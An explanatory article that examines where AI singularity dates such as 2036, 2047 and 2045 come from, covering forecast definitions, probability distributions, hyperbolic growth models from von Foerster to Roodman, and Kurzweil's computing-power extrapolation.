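# The 2036 date in AI forecasting: where singularity dates come from and how much weight they deserve

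## What a singularity date claims

AI forecasters use 2036 as a cut-off year, estimating how likely an event is to happen by then. It is not a forecast that the singularity will come in 2036. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by AI, becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. Public discussion has tied many years to it or to milestones near it, including 2027, 2029, 2045 and 2047. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of bringing about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within 20 years. A footnote in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the end of that period as 2036. A survey of AI researchers in 2016 also used round intervals of 10 and 20 years, asking for the chance of various milestones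 by 2026 and by 2036, according to *Through a Glass Darkly* in the magazine Asterisk.

No influential forecast names 2036 as the year of the singularity itself. The nearest is Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, a survey in which 2036 is the first year of a 25-year answer range. Emerj, a firm that studies business uses of AI, asked 32 researchers with doctorates when they expected the singularity. The most popular answer was "2036-2060", chosen by 24 percent, or seven or eight people, followed by "Likely never".

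To interpret a singularity date, readers need to know which event it refers to and how likely the forecaster thought that event was to happen by then. Headlines often leave out one or the other.

### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

The word "singularity" entered this debate through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician by a friend. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form people know. The one-sentence passage gives no date and does not mention thinking machines.

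The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". AI companies now call the loop recursive self-improvement.

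Good's argument shows how a loop could arise, but not how strong it would be. That depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If each one makes possible a further improvement half its size, the gains shrink towards zero and add up to twice the first one. If each is at least as large as the last, the total keeps growing, at least until the machines run short of chips and electricity or reach the limits of physics. Sceptics expect improvements to get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. Believers answer that a cleverer machine is also better at finding hard ones.

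The term's modern meaning comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reserved the word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he described as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge saw AI as only one possible route. He thought large computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge closely enough with computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

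In his sceptical essay *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) points out that the technological singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, which is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by going to infinity at a finite date. Many proponents, he observes, argue only for exponential growth, and an exponential curve stays finite at every date. It keeps getting steeper, but no point on it differs in kind from any other. Anyone who wants to get a date from such a curve must first choose a threshold, and the date will depend on that choice.

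Proponents have never agreed on a definition of the singularity. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) lists disagreements about its causes, its timescale, and even whether it is an event or a period. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Within a week, experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) replied that we were not, because AI could not yet make itself smarter. In December, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported that Altman put humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, his statements moved the singularity from the present to the future in under five months, while AI kept improving. It is more likely that the word is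 used loosely. Axios defined the singularity as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution, and AI systems that help build their successors arguably already meet that definition, which is much less demanding than Vinge's.

### Milestones with a test attached

Most serious forecasters therefore ask about more definite milestones. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. OpenAI's definition, as quoted by TIME, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, collects several others. One requires AI to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive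 tasks. Another tests AI in ten domains of general intelligence, such as reasoning and memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent on that scale, and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

Surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The research group AI Impacts uses a far stricter definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, defines HLMI as machines that, without help, can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers told respondents to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself the advantage. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text, confuse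 the two definitions at one point, attaching the Müller and Bostrom wording to a result from the AI Impacts survey.

The same survey asked when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but of full automation only by 2116. The two events sound almost the same, so much of the gap may come from how the questions were worded.

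Transformative AI, the milestone behind the 2036 date, is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a high bar, because when Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the change after any other event, including the Black Death and both world wars. Unlike definitions based on capability, this one describes the AI's effect on the world and leaves open what the AI can do.

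An AI system with no body that could do any job a person can do at a screen, as well as the best experts and for less than their wages, would meet most definitions of AGI. It would not meet the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, which covers every task, including physical ones such as installing the electrical wiring in a new home. When Grace and colleagues asked about that task separately, their respondents expected it to be 17 years away. The system would also fall short of full automation of labour, because it could not do an electrician's job. Whether it counted as transformative AI would depend on how people used it. A forecaster could therefore consistently expect AGI in 2028 and HLMI in 2045.

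Writers who swap these terms can produce singularity dates that no forecaster gave. An Emerj article openly replaced "HLMI" with "AGI" when describing Müller and Bostrom's survey, and with "the singularity" when describing the 2016 AI Impacts survey. The second replacement turned a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 into a 50% chance of the singularity by 2061. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* likewise introduced an analysis of AGI forecasts as predictions of "the AI singularity".

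### Capability, deployment and social change

A forecaster who has settled on a definition must still choose which date to forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is widely used in products and workplaces; and when it measurably changes productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. The delays between them can be long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity arrived two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the old delays may be a poor guide to AI, although firms still have to reorganise their work around a new tool. According to the RAND review, a computer scientist who expects "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may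 both be right.

Survey dates fall at the early end of this sequence. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a machine to do the task within a year if it chose to, so a task can count as feasible before that machine exists.

Transformative AI should have one of the later dates, because it is defined by its effects, but Muehlhauser moved it earlier. He explained that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact to be visible within the next few decades, but saw a decent chance that developments in AI would by then have more or less "locked in" that impact. He compared this to the industrial revolution, whose effects may have been all but certain by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. The concern is reasonable but hard to check, since few people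 in 1810 could have confirmed that those effects were locked in.

### From a belief to a year

A forecaster's timeline is a set of probabilities for when a stated milestone will arrive. The forecaster can give the probability for a chosen year, as in "10 percent by 2036", or the year by which the probability reaches a chosen level. The median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The mode is the most likely date, and the mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability.

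Beliefs about when an AI milestone will arrive are seldom symmetrical, because the event cannot happen before today and might take a century. The median, mode and mean, which coincide in a bell curve, therefore usually differ. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, is a convenient model for such beliefs. For example, at the end of 2026 a person might have a median waiting time of ten years and a sigma (the width of the bell curve on the logarithmic scale) of 1. That person would put about two-thirds of the probability between 3.7 and 27 years, which are ten years divided and multiplied by e (about 2.718).

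If the median is m years, the mode is m × e^(−σ²) and the mean is m × e^(σ²/2). The 10th and 90th percentiles are m × e^(−1.28σ) and m × e^(1.28σ). For this person, the results are as follows.

| Reading of the belief | Years after the end of 2026 | Date | Chance that the event has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent point | 2.8 | late 2029 | 10% |
| Mode | 3.7 | 2030 | 16% |
| Median | 10 | end of 2036 | 50% |
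| Mean | 16.5 | 2043 | 69% |
| 90 percent point | 36 | about 2063 | 90% |

Newspapers could accurately report this person's forecast as 2030 (the most likely year), 2036 (the year by which the person gives the event even odds), or 2043 (the average). Even the chance that it happens in 2030 is only about 6.5 percent, and the chance that it happens in 2036 itself is about 4 percent.

Headlines tend to use the early end of a forecast's range. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) ran under a headline that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". The Live Science article has 2026 in its headline and "before 2040" in the line beneath. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined answers to a single question gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, a spread of twenty years.

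A mean date also can't be calculated for anyone who thinks the singularity might never happen, because the average would include an infinite wait. In Emerj's survey, 21 percent of the researchers who responded thought the singularity was unlikely ever to occur. A median date still exists as long as "never" gets less than half of the probability.

A forecast date also depends on when the forecaster makes it. Suppose the person in the example reaches the end of 2036, the event has not happened, and nothing else has changed their mind. Dates through 2036 are now ruled out, and the median of the remaining distribution falls in mid-2046. This shift of almost ten years in ten years follows from the original belief, though it looks like a mistake.

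### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events they call 10 percent likely happens. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. A weather forecaster makes a new forecast every day, but "at least 10 percent by 2036" is a single forecast, and either outcome is compatible with it.

The Brier score, a rule for scoring forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10 percent scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not, while a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 or 0.36. Comparing scores shows which forecast did better, but one event is not enough to tell skill from luck. For AGI there are no completed cases to score, which Sarma and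 colleagues count among the main weaknesses of the field. They credit the forecasting platform Metaculus with strong calibration on questions that have been resolved, but warn that success on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

A forecast can't be given a Brier score without a probability. Altman's remarks of July and December 2026 gave no probability and no test, so it is hard to see what could count against them. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already spent three decades making claims like Vinge's "within thirty years", so Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The dates are exact, but "surprised" could mean that he saw a 5 percent chance or a 25 percent chance of it arriving outside that window.

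Good, whom Vinge quotes, did give a rough probability. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. His phrase could mean 51 percent or 95 percent. The forecast was a bad mistake if he meant 95 percent, but if he meant 51 percent we can learn almost nothing about his judgement from it, because he could expect almost half of such claims to be wrong.

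## 13 November 2026: a date from population growth

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. That day has passed. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the actual population at about 8.3 billion. The 1960 paper forecast a population singularity, but other researchers have since applied its method to the world economy and to AI.

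### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A population that grows by 2 percent every year doubles about every 35 years. This is exponential growth, which never reaches infinity, so it yields a date only once someone picks a threshold. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has to pick one when he bases his singularity date on trends in computing power.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size. Suppose the rate doubles each time a population doubles. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next takes 20, then 10, then 5. Any number of these periods adds up to less than 80 years, so the population passes every finite size before year 80.

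A short calculation gives the same result. Let x be the population, t the date and a a constant. If the percentage growth rate is proportional to x, the yearly increase is proportional to x squared:

dx/dt = a × x²

The trick is to follow 1/x instead of x. Its rate of change is

d(1/x)/dt = −(1/x²) × dx/dt = −a

so 1/x falls by the same amount every year. A straight line that keeps falling must reach zero at some date T, and when 1/x is zero, x is infinite. Hence 1/x = a × (T − t) or, with C standing for 1/a,

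x = C/(T − t)

Growth does not have to follow the square exactly to produce a date. If the yearly increase is proportional to x^(1+B), then for any B above zero, x^(−B) falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a particular date. When B is zero, growth is exponential and there is no such date.

Two population figures are enough to work out T. Take 1.65 billion people in 1900 and 3.0 billion in 1960. Since C is the same in both years,

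1.65 × (T − 1900) = 3.0 × (T − 1960)

which gives T ≈ 2033 and C ≈ 220 billion. The curve then implies 220/7.3, or about 30 billion people, in 2026. If the figure for 1900 is 1.60 billion instead, a change of 3 percent, T moves to about 2029 and the implied population in 2026 jumps to 80 billion. Small errors in old data can shift the date by years, and they matter even more for the population just before it.

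### The 1960 calculation

Population models of the time usually assumed that crowding slows growth, which produces an S-shaped curve. These curves fitted fruit fly populations in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster and his co-authors, all at the University of Illinois, thought people might be different because they communicate. Creatures that cannot cooperate compete for food, whereas people can form a coalition and act as one against nature. A bigger coalition may be more capable, and the growth rate would then rise with the population.

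To test this, they searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copies of others. They let the data determine the date, the scale and the exponent together, and arrived at

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola derived above. The estimates typically lay about 7 percent from the curve.

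The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, with an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, or roughly 2021 to 2032. The choice of day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The forecast was also conditional. The article concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death" unless people set up a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady. In 1960 that would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster, who had wanted to show that a model with fixed rules was hopeless and that humanity should act on population growth.

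Readers could easily miss the condition. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". Several readers wrote to Science, and according to a list of follow-ups kept by Umpleby, of George Washington University, von Foerster and his two co-authors replied in 1962 under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is a calculation of what happens if a trend continues, while a forecast includes the claim that it will. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the fixed date and the talk of a squeeze made the Science article memorable, although most readers were likely to get lost in its mathematics.

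### What population did instead

The table compares the 1960 equation, evaluated at the middle of each year, with the actual population. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) provides the actual figures up to 1999, and *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) provides the last one.

| Year | 1960 equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
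|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

For about three decades, the population was larger than the curve predicted. Umpleby's 1987 article in Science was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to MacEachern, the curve stopped being accurate around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

The growth rate departed from the forecast much earlier. It peaked at 2.1 percent a year around 1970 and then fell. The equation required it to keep rising, to 3.7 percent by 2000 and 10 percent by 2017. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the departure from the hyperbola to within a few years of the 1960 article. The slowdown didn't show in the totals for two more decades because the population was already above the curve, so the forecast still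 looked accurate in 1987 to anyone who checked only the totals.

Cohen said that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children, but the curve described the period before that choice became widespread well. Yakovenko plotted 1/N against time using modern data and found a nearly straight line from 1800 to 2000. Extending that line implies an infinite population in 2030, about three years from the original date. After 2000 the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko expects population to peak at 8.2 billion in 2030, whereas the United Nations, according to Hektoen International, expects a peak of 10.3 billion by the mid-2080s.

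### 2052 and 2047: later fits

Johansen and Sornette applied the method to population, world output and stock-market indices. They let the exponent vary, and the plain curve fitted to population put the singularity in 2078. They found this date unreliable, so they added oscillations whose cycles shorten by a fixed ratio as the singularity approaches, which moved the best fit to 2056. They then repeated the fit on eight versions of the population data, leaving out early or late points, and settled on 2052, plus or minus ten years. One version, which stopped at 1970, gave a clearly different result.

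Adding the oscillations cut the typical error to about a quarter of what it was, but the new curve has seven adjustable numbers and the population series is short, so a close fit is weak evidence that the curve is right. A similar formula gave a Dow Jones index of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The two researchers said to take that projection with a "hand-full of salt". The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

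Johansen and Sornette interpreted the singularity in the equations as a change of regime, not an infinite population, and they took the slowdown since 1970 as a sign that the change had begun. They may be right, but if both acceleration and deceleration support the theory, it is hard to say what population figures would count against it.

David Roodman of Open Philanthropy used gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, instead of population because he thought it was a better guide to the capacity to innovate. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) starts with an estimated GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. A hyperbolic curve fits these figures well. If extended, the curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times the 2007 level, and infinity in 2047.

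A smooth curve can't account for plagues, wars or lucky inventions, so Roodman built a model that includes chance. At each moment, the economy's growth depends partly on its current size and partly on a random shock. The shocks have lasting effects because they change the economy's size, and a larger economy tends to grow faster. When Roodman ran 20 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE in one and still had not exploded by 5000 CE in others. The median date of explosion was 1527 for histories starting in 10,000 BCE. For histories starting from the actual economy of 2019, it was 2047, with a 95 percent range of plus or minus 16 years.

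That range covers the random shocks and the uncertainty in the fitted numbers, but not the larger worry that the model has the wrong form. Roodman tested for this by fitting the model to the data before a given year and checking where the next actual figure fell among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly. Instead, GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, the next two figures, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th, and all four figures since 1990 were low. The recent figures matter most for the 2047 date, since they show that the economy is now growing more slowly and steadily than the model implies.

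Roodman's date of 2047 matches the median date for HLMI in Grace and colleagues' survey only by coincidence. Roodman used no data on AI, and his date is for infinite output, which he regards as impossible. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, his colleague Tom Davidson draws a more usable forecast from the same model. It gives a 50 percent chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

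Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the model stops working beyond a certain point. For example, real inventions take time to spread, and that delay is enough to keep output finite, though possibly enormous. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the long-run economy is probably unstable, and that if the old pattern does continue, AI is the most plausible channel for the next explosion.

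### Garfinkel's objections

All this assumes that growth has been accelerating for thousands of years. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence for that claim. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but this could have been a single transition from one kind of economy to another rather than part of a long-standing trend. If so, it gives no reason to expect growth to become infinite on any date.

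Much of the early data is close to guesswork. The economist Michael Kremer published the best-known hyperbolic account of population in 1993, and as far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel also used population data up to 1700 to estimate B, the exponent that determines whether the model gives a singularity date. The plausible range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data could not rule out ordinary exponential growth. Garfinkel put little weight on this result because the data was so poor.

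The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought that discarding them removed only one piece of evidence. The main rival account splits history into three periods of exponential growth, which needs more adjustable parameters than a single curve and fits the data since 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. That seems right. Both sides therefore expect growth to accelerate after 1500, so the data from that period, though the best available, cannot show which account is correct.

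Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to a singularity. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, he estimated B at about 0.55 for GWP. He accepted that growth may speed up in separate episodes and that these may all be in the past. But he pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson, who favours the episodic account, used the spacing of past episodes to argue that another could come within a century.

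Yakovenko's later results give Garfinkel some support. The straight line towards 2030 begins only around 1700, and earlier data follow a much slower curve that would not reach infinity until 3130. On Yakovenko's figures, Elizabeth I would have predicted doomsday about 1,100 years too late, not to within 110 years as von Foerster and his colleagues had claimed.

### AI in place of people

In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes the feedback loop behind the old acceleration, in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke when richer families chose to have fewer children, because extra output then no longer produced extra people, and so no longer automatically produced more researchers.

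In the blog post *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) suggests that AI could repair the feedback loop by turning money into researchers. A company that earns more can buy more chips, run more copies of an AI researcher on them, and use the resulting inventions to earn still more. Unlike a child, a copy does not need twenty years of upbringing and education.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) connects this argument to standard growth theory. In the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find, so keeping growth steady takes ever more researchers. That would explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years while research has expanded. If more output can also lead to more researchers, growth can accelerate in the same models.

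Roodman gives an example of how quickly a complete loop can build up. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. There is now four times as much to invest, so each input gains 4 units in the next generation, rising from 2 to 6. Output reaches 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

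The example assumes that every input can grow together. AI could supply the labour and much of the skill, but inventors may still have to wait for experiments, factories and customers. If any of these grows slowly, it can hold back the rest. Christiano thinks the change would probably be gradual enough to notice. In his illustration, the automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years. When that part reaches a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth. One or two years later, it adds about 10.

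Even if AI restores the loop, the old dates would not apply. Von Foerster's constant C reflects how fast people once turned extra food and better tools into surviving children. The speed of a loop that runs through AI would depend on the supply of chips and electricity and on how much useful research each copy of the AI does, none of which can be estimated from population history.

### A Tuesday in 2034

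If AI were already driving its own progress in this way, a hyperbola might show up in data about AI itself. In a half-joking blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) looked for a hyperbola in five series: scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the time between major releases; the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

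For each series, Pedersen tried many possible singularity dates and checked which gave the best-fitting hyperbola. Four of the five series had no best date, and the fit kept improving as the date moved further away. This happened because a straight line fitted those series best, and a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost straight. Only the count of papers had a best date, on a Tuesday in 2034. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them was growing toward infinity.

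The data do not show that machines were improving at a constant rate, though the joke about excitement is fair. An exam score cannot go above 100 percent, so it would level off however fast the models improved. Pedersen took the logarithm of the text-per-dollar figures before fitting them, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. The Copilot series had only two points, which a hyperbola of this kind can fit perfectly. These series are therefore poor evidence for or against a singularity.

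A reader later found that three of the exam scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and reran the calculation. The date stayed the same to the millisecond because it depended only on the number of papers.

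## 2045: Kurzweil's date from computing power

The best-known singularity date is 2045. Ray Kurzweil arrived at it by tracking how much computing power $1,000 buys each year and estimating when that amount will far exceed the power of human brains.

### Moravec's retina and Vinge's window

Kurzweil took part of his method from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec estimates the brain's computing power from that of the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer must carry out 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

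The weak step is the last one, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as the retina, and that programmers could imitate it just as efficiently. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate of 10¹³, which he got by scaling up by the number of neurons. From the falling cost of computing, he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that level by about 2020 or 2030. His paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

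Moravec also argued that AI had disappointed so many people only because computers were too weak. Until about 1990, AI and robotics researchers had computers that ran a million instructions per second. The machines got cheaper but no faster. When speeds rose a hundredfold in the 1990s, robots began to manage tasks such as driving long distances.

Vinge relied on hardware too. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of his 1993 essay, he notes that three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depend on better computers, and that hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate. He therefore expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. That date has passed, but his wider range of 2005 to 2030 has not ended. People still cite his forecast, and Smith (2026) recalls it as a famous prediction in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

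### From one brain to 2029

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) combined Moravec's estimate with two others. Each takes a part of the brain that researchers had imitated on a computer and scales up the computation to the whole brain.

| Part imitated | Calculations per second | Scaling | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing in the retina | 10⁹ | Brain is 75,000 times heavier | About 10¹⁴ |
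| Locating sounds | 10¹¹ | Uses at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons | About 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum | 10⁸ | Brain has 10¹¹ neurons | About 10¹⁵ |

To be cautious, Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹, but he thought this might be necessary only for copying a particular person's mind. He took the agreement between the estimates as evidence for the method. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three estimates start from sensing or movement and assume that reasoning needs about as much computation per neuron.

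The 2045 date also depends on the trend in computing power per dollar. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 bought had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), explains this speeding up with a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and engineers use computers to gain more knowledge, so W grows at a rate proportional to itself. That alone gives ordinary exponential growth. But the industry's spending also grows exponentially, and more spending means more computers to work with:

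dW/dt = k × e^(ct) × W

Here k and c are constants. The percentage growth rate, k × e^(ct), itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil also considered hyperbolic equations such as dW/dt = W², but he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

His fit to the historical data is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. This gives 10¹⁶, or one brain, in 2023. The main text of the book reads 2025 from a chart, then moves the date to about 2020 by counting on specialised chips and idle computers on the internet. Kurzweil allowed roughly another decade for the software, which brings him close to 2029, his date for human-level AI.

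Kurzweil expected researchers to get the software largely by studying the brain. He thought that in the 2020s they would send billions of microscopic robots through its blood vessels to scan it from the inside, but no curve supports that decade.

### The threshold behind 2045

Kurzweil's singularity requires more than one artificial brain for $1,000. He estimated the combined power of ten billion human brains at 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and he assumed that by 2030 the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computation, which is a billion times $1,000. The machines bought in a single year would then provide 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains combined.

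Kurzweil didn't call this level of computing power the singularity, because it would not yet profoundly expand human intelligence. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. The computing power bought in a year would then be a billion times that of all human brains combined, so he set the date at 2045.

Nothing special happens at a factor of a billion, and elsewhere in the same chapter Kurzweil describes the singularity as an expansion of intelligence "by a factor of trillions". If spending stays at $1 trillion a year, his formula gives 2034 for a thousand times all human brainpower, 2042 for a million times, 2049 for a billion times and 2055 for a trillion times. A factor of about 5,000 would give 2036.

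The formula and the appendix both give 2049, not 2045, as the date for Kurzweil's own threshold. The chapter reaches the mid-2040s only by jumping from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ about 13 years later, which would require computing power per dollar to double every five months. Kurzweil thought specialised chips and shared computers might raise the starting figure to 10²⁰, but computing power per dollar would still have to double every eight months.

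The writer Kevin Kelly criticised the idea in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil answered that the word referred to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. Densities there are finite, but an outside observer can hardly see any further. This clarifies the term but doesn't supply a year, because how far ahead people can see depends on how much they understand, and Kurzweil expects their understanding to grow.

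### How much the brain estimate matters

Kurzweil estimated that if the brain needs 1,000 times more computation than he assumed, the singularity would come only about eight years later. He put the delay at about 15 years if his figure was too low by a factor of a million, and 21 years for a factor of a billion. His formula gives similar results.

| Calculations per second for one brain | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys ten billion brains |
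|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil's figure) | 2023 | 2049 |
| 10¹⁹ (1,000 times higher) | 2031 | 2055 |
| 10²² (a million times higher) | 2039 | 2061 |
| 10²⁵ (a billion times higher) | 2046 | 2066 |

If Kurzweil underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of 1,000, computers would need about ten more doublings to make up the difference. If each doubling takes less than a year, the delay is less than ten years. If computing power per dollar doubles only every two years, the same error delays the date by 20 years, and an error of a factor of a million delays it by 40. Kurzweil's date is therefore much more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power.

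Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was good. He expected them to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Cheap machines fell behind his forecast. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,599 in 2022, performs about 83 trillion standard calculations per second. That is 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, about a two-hundredth of what the formula gives for 2023. Neural networks can work with less precise numbers, which the card handles several times faster, but even at that speed it falls short of the formula.

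### Objections to the date

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that faster hardware would not be enough. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen saw three ways to get the necessary software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in science, because researchers had barely begun.

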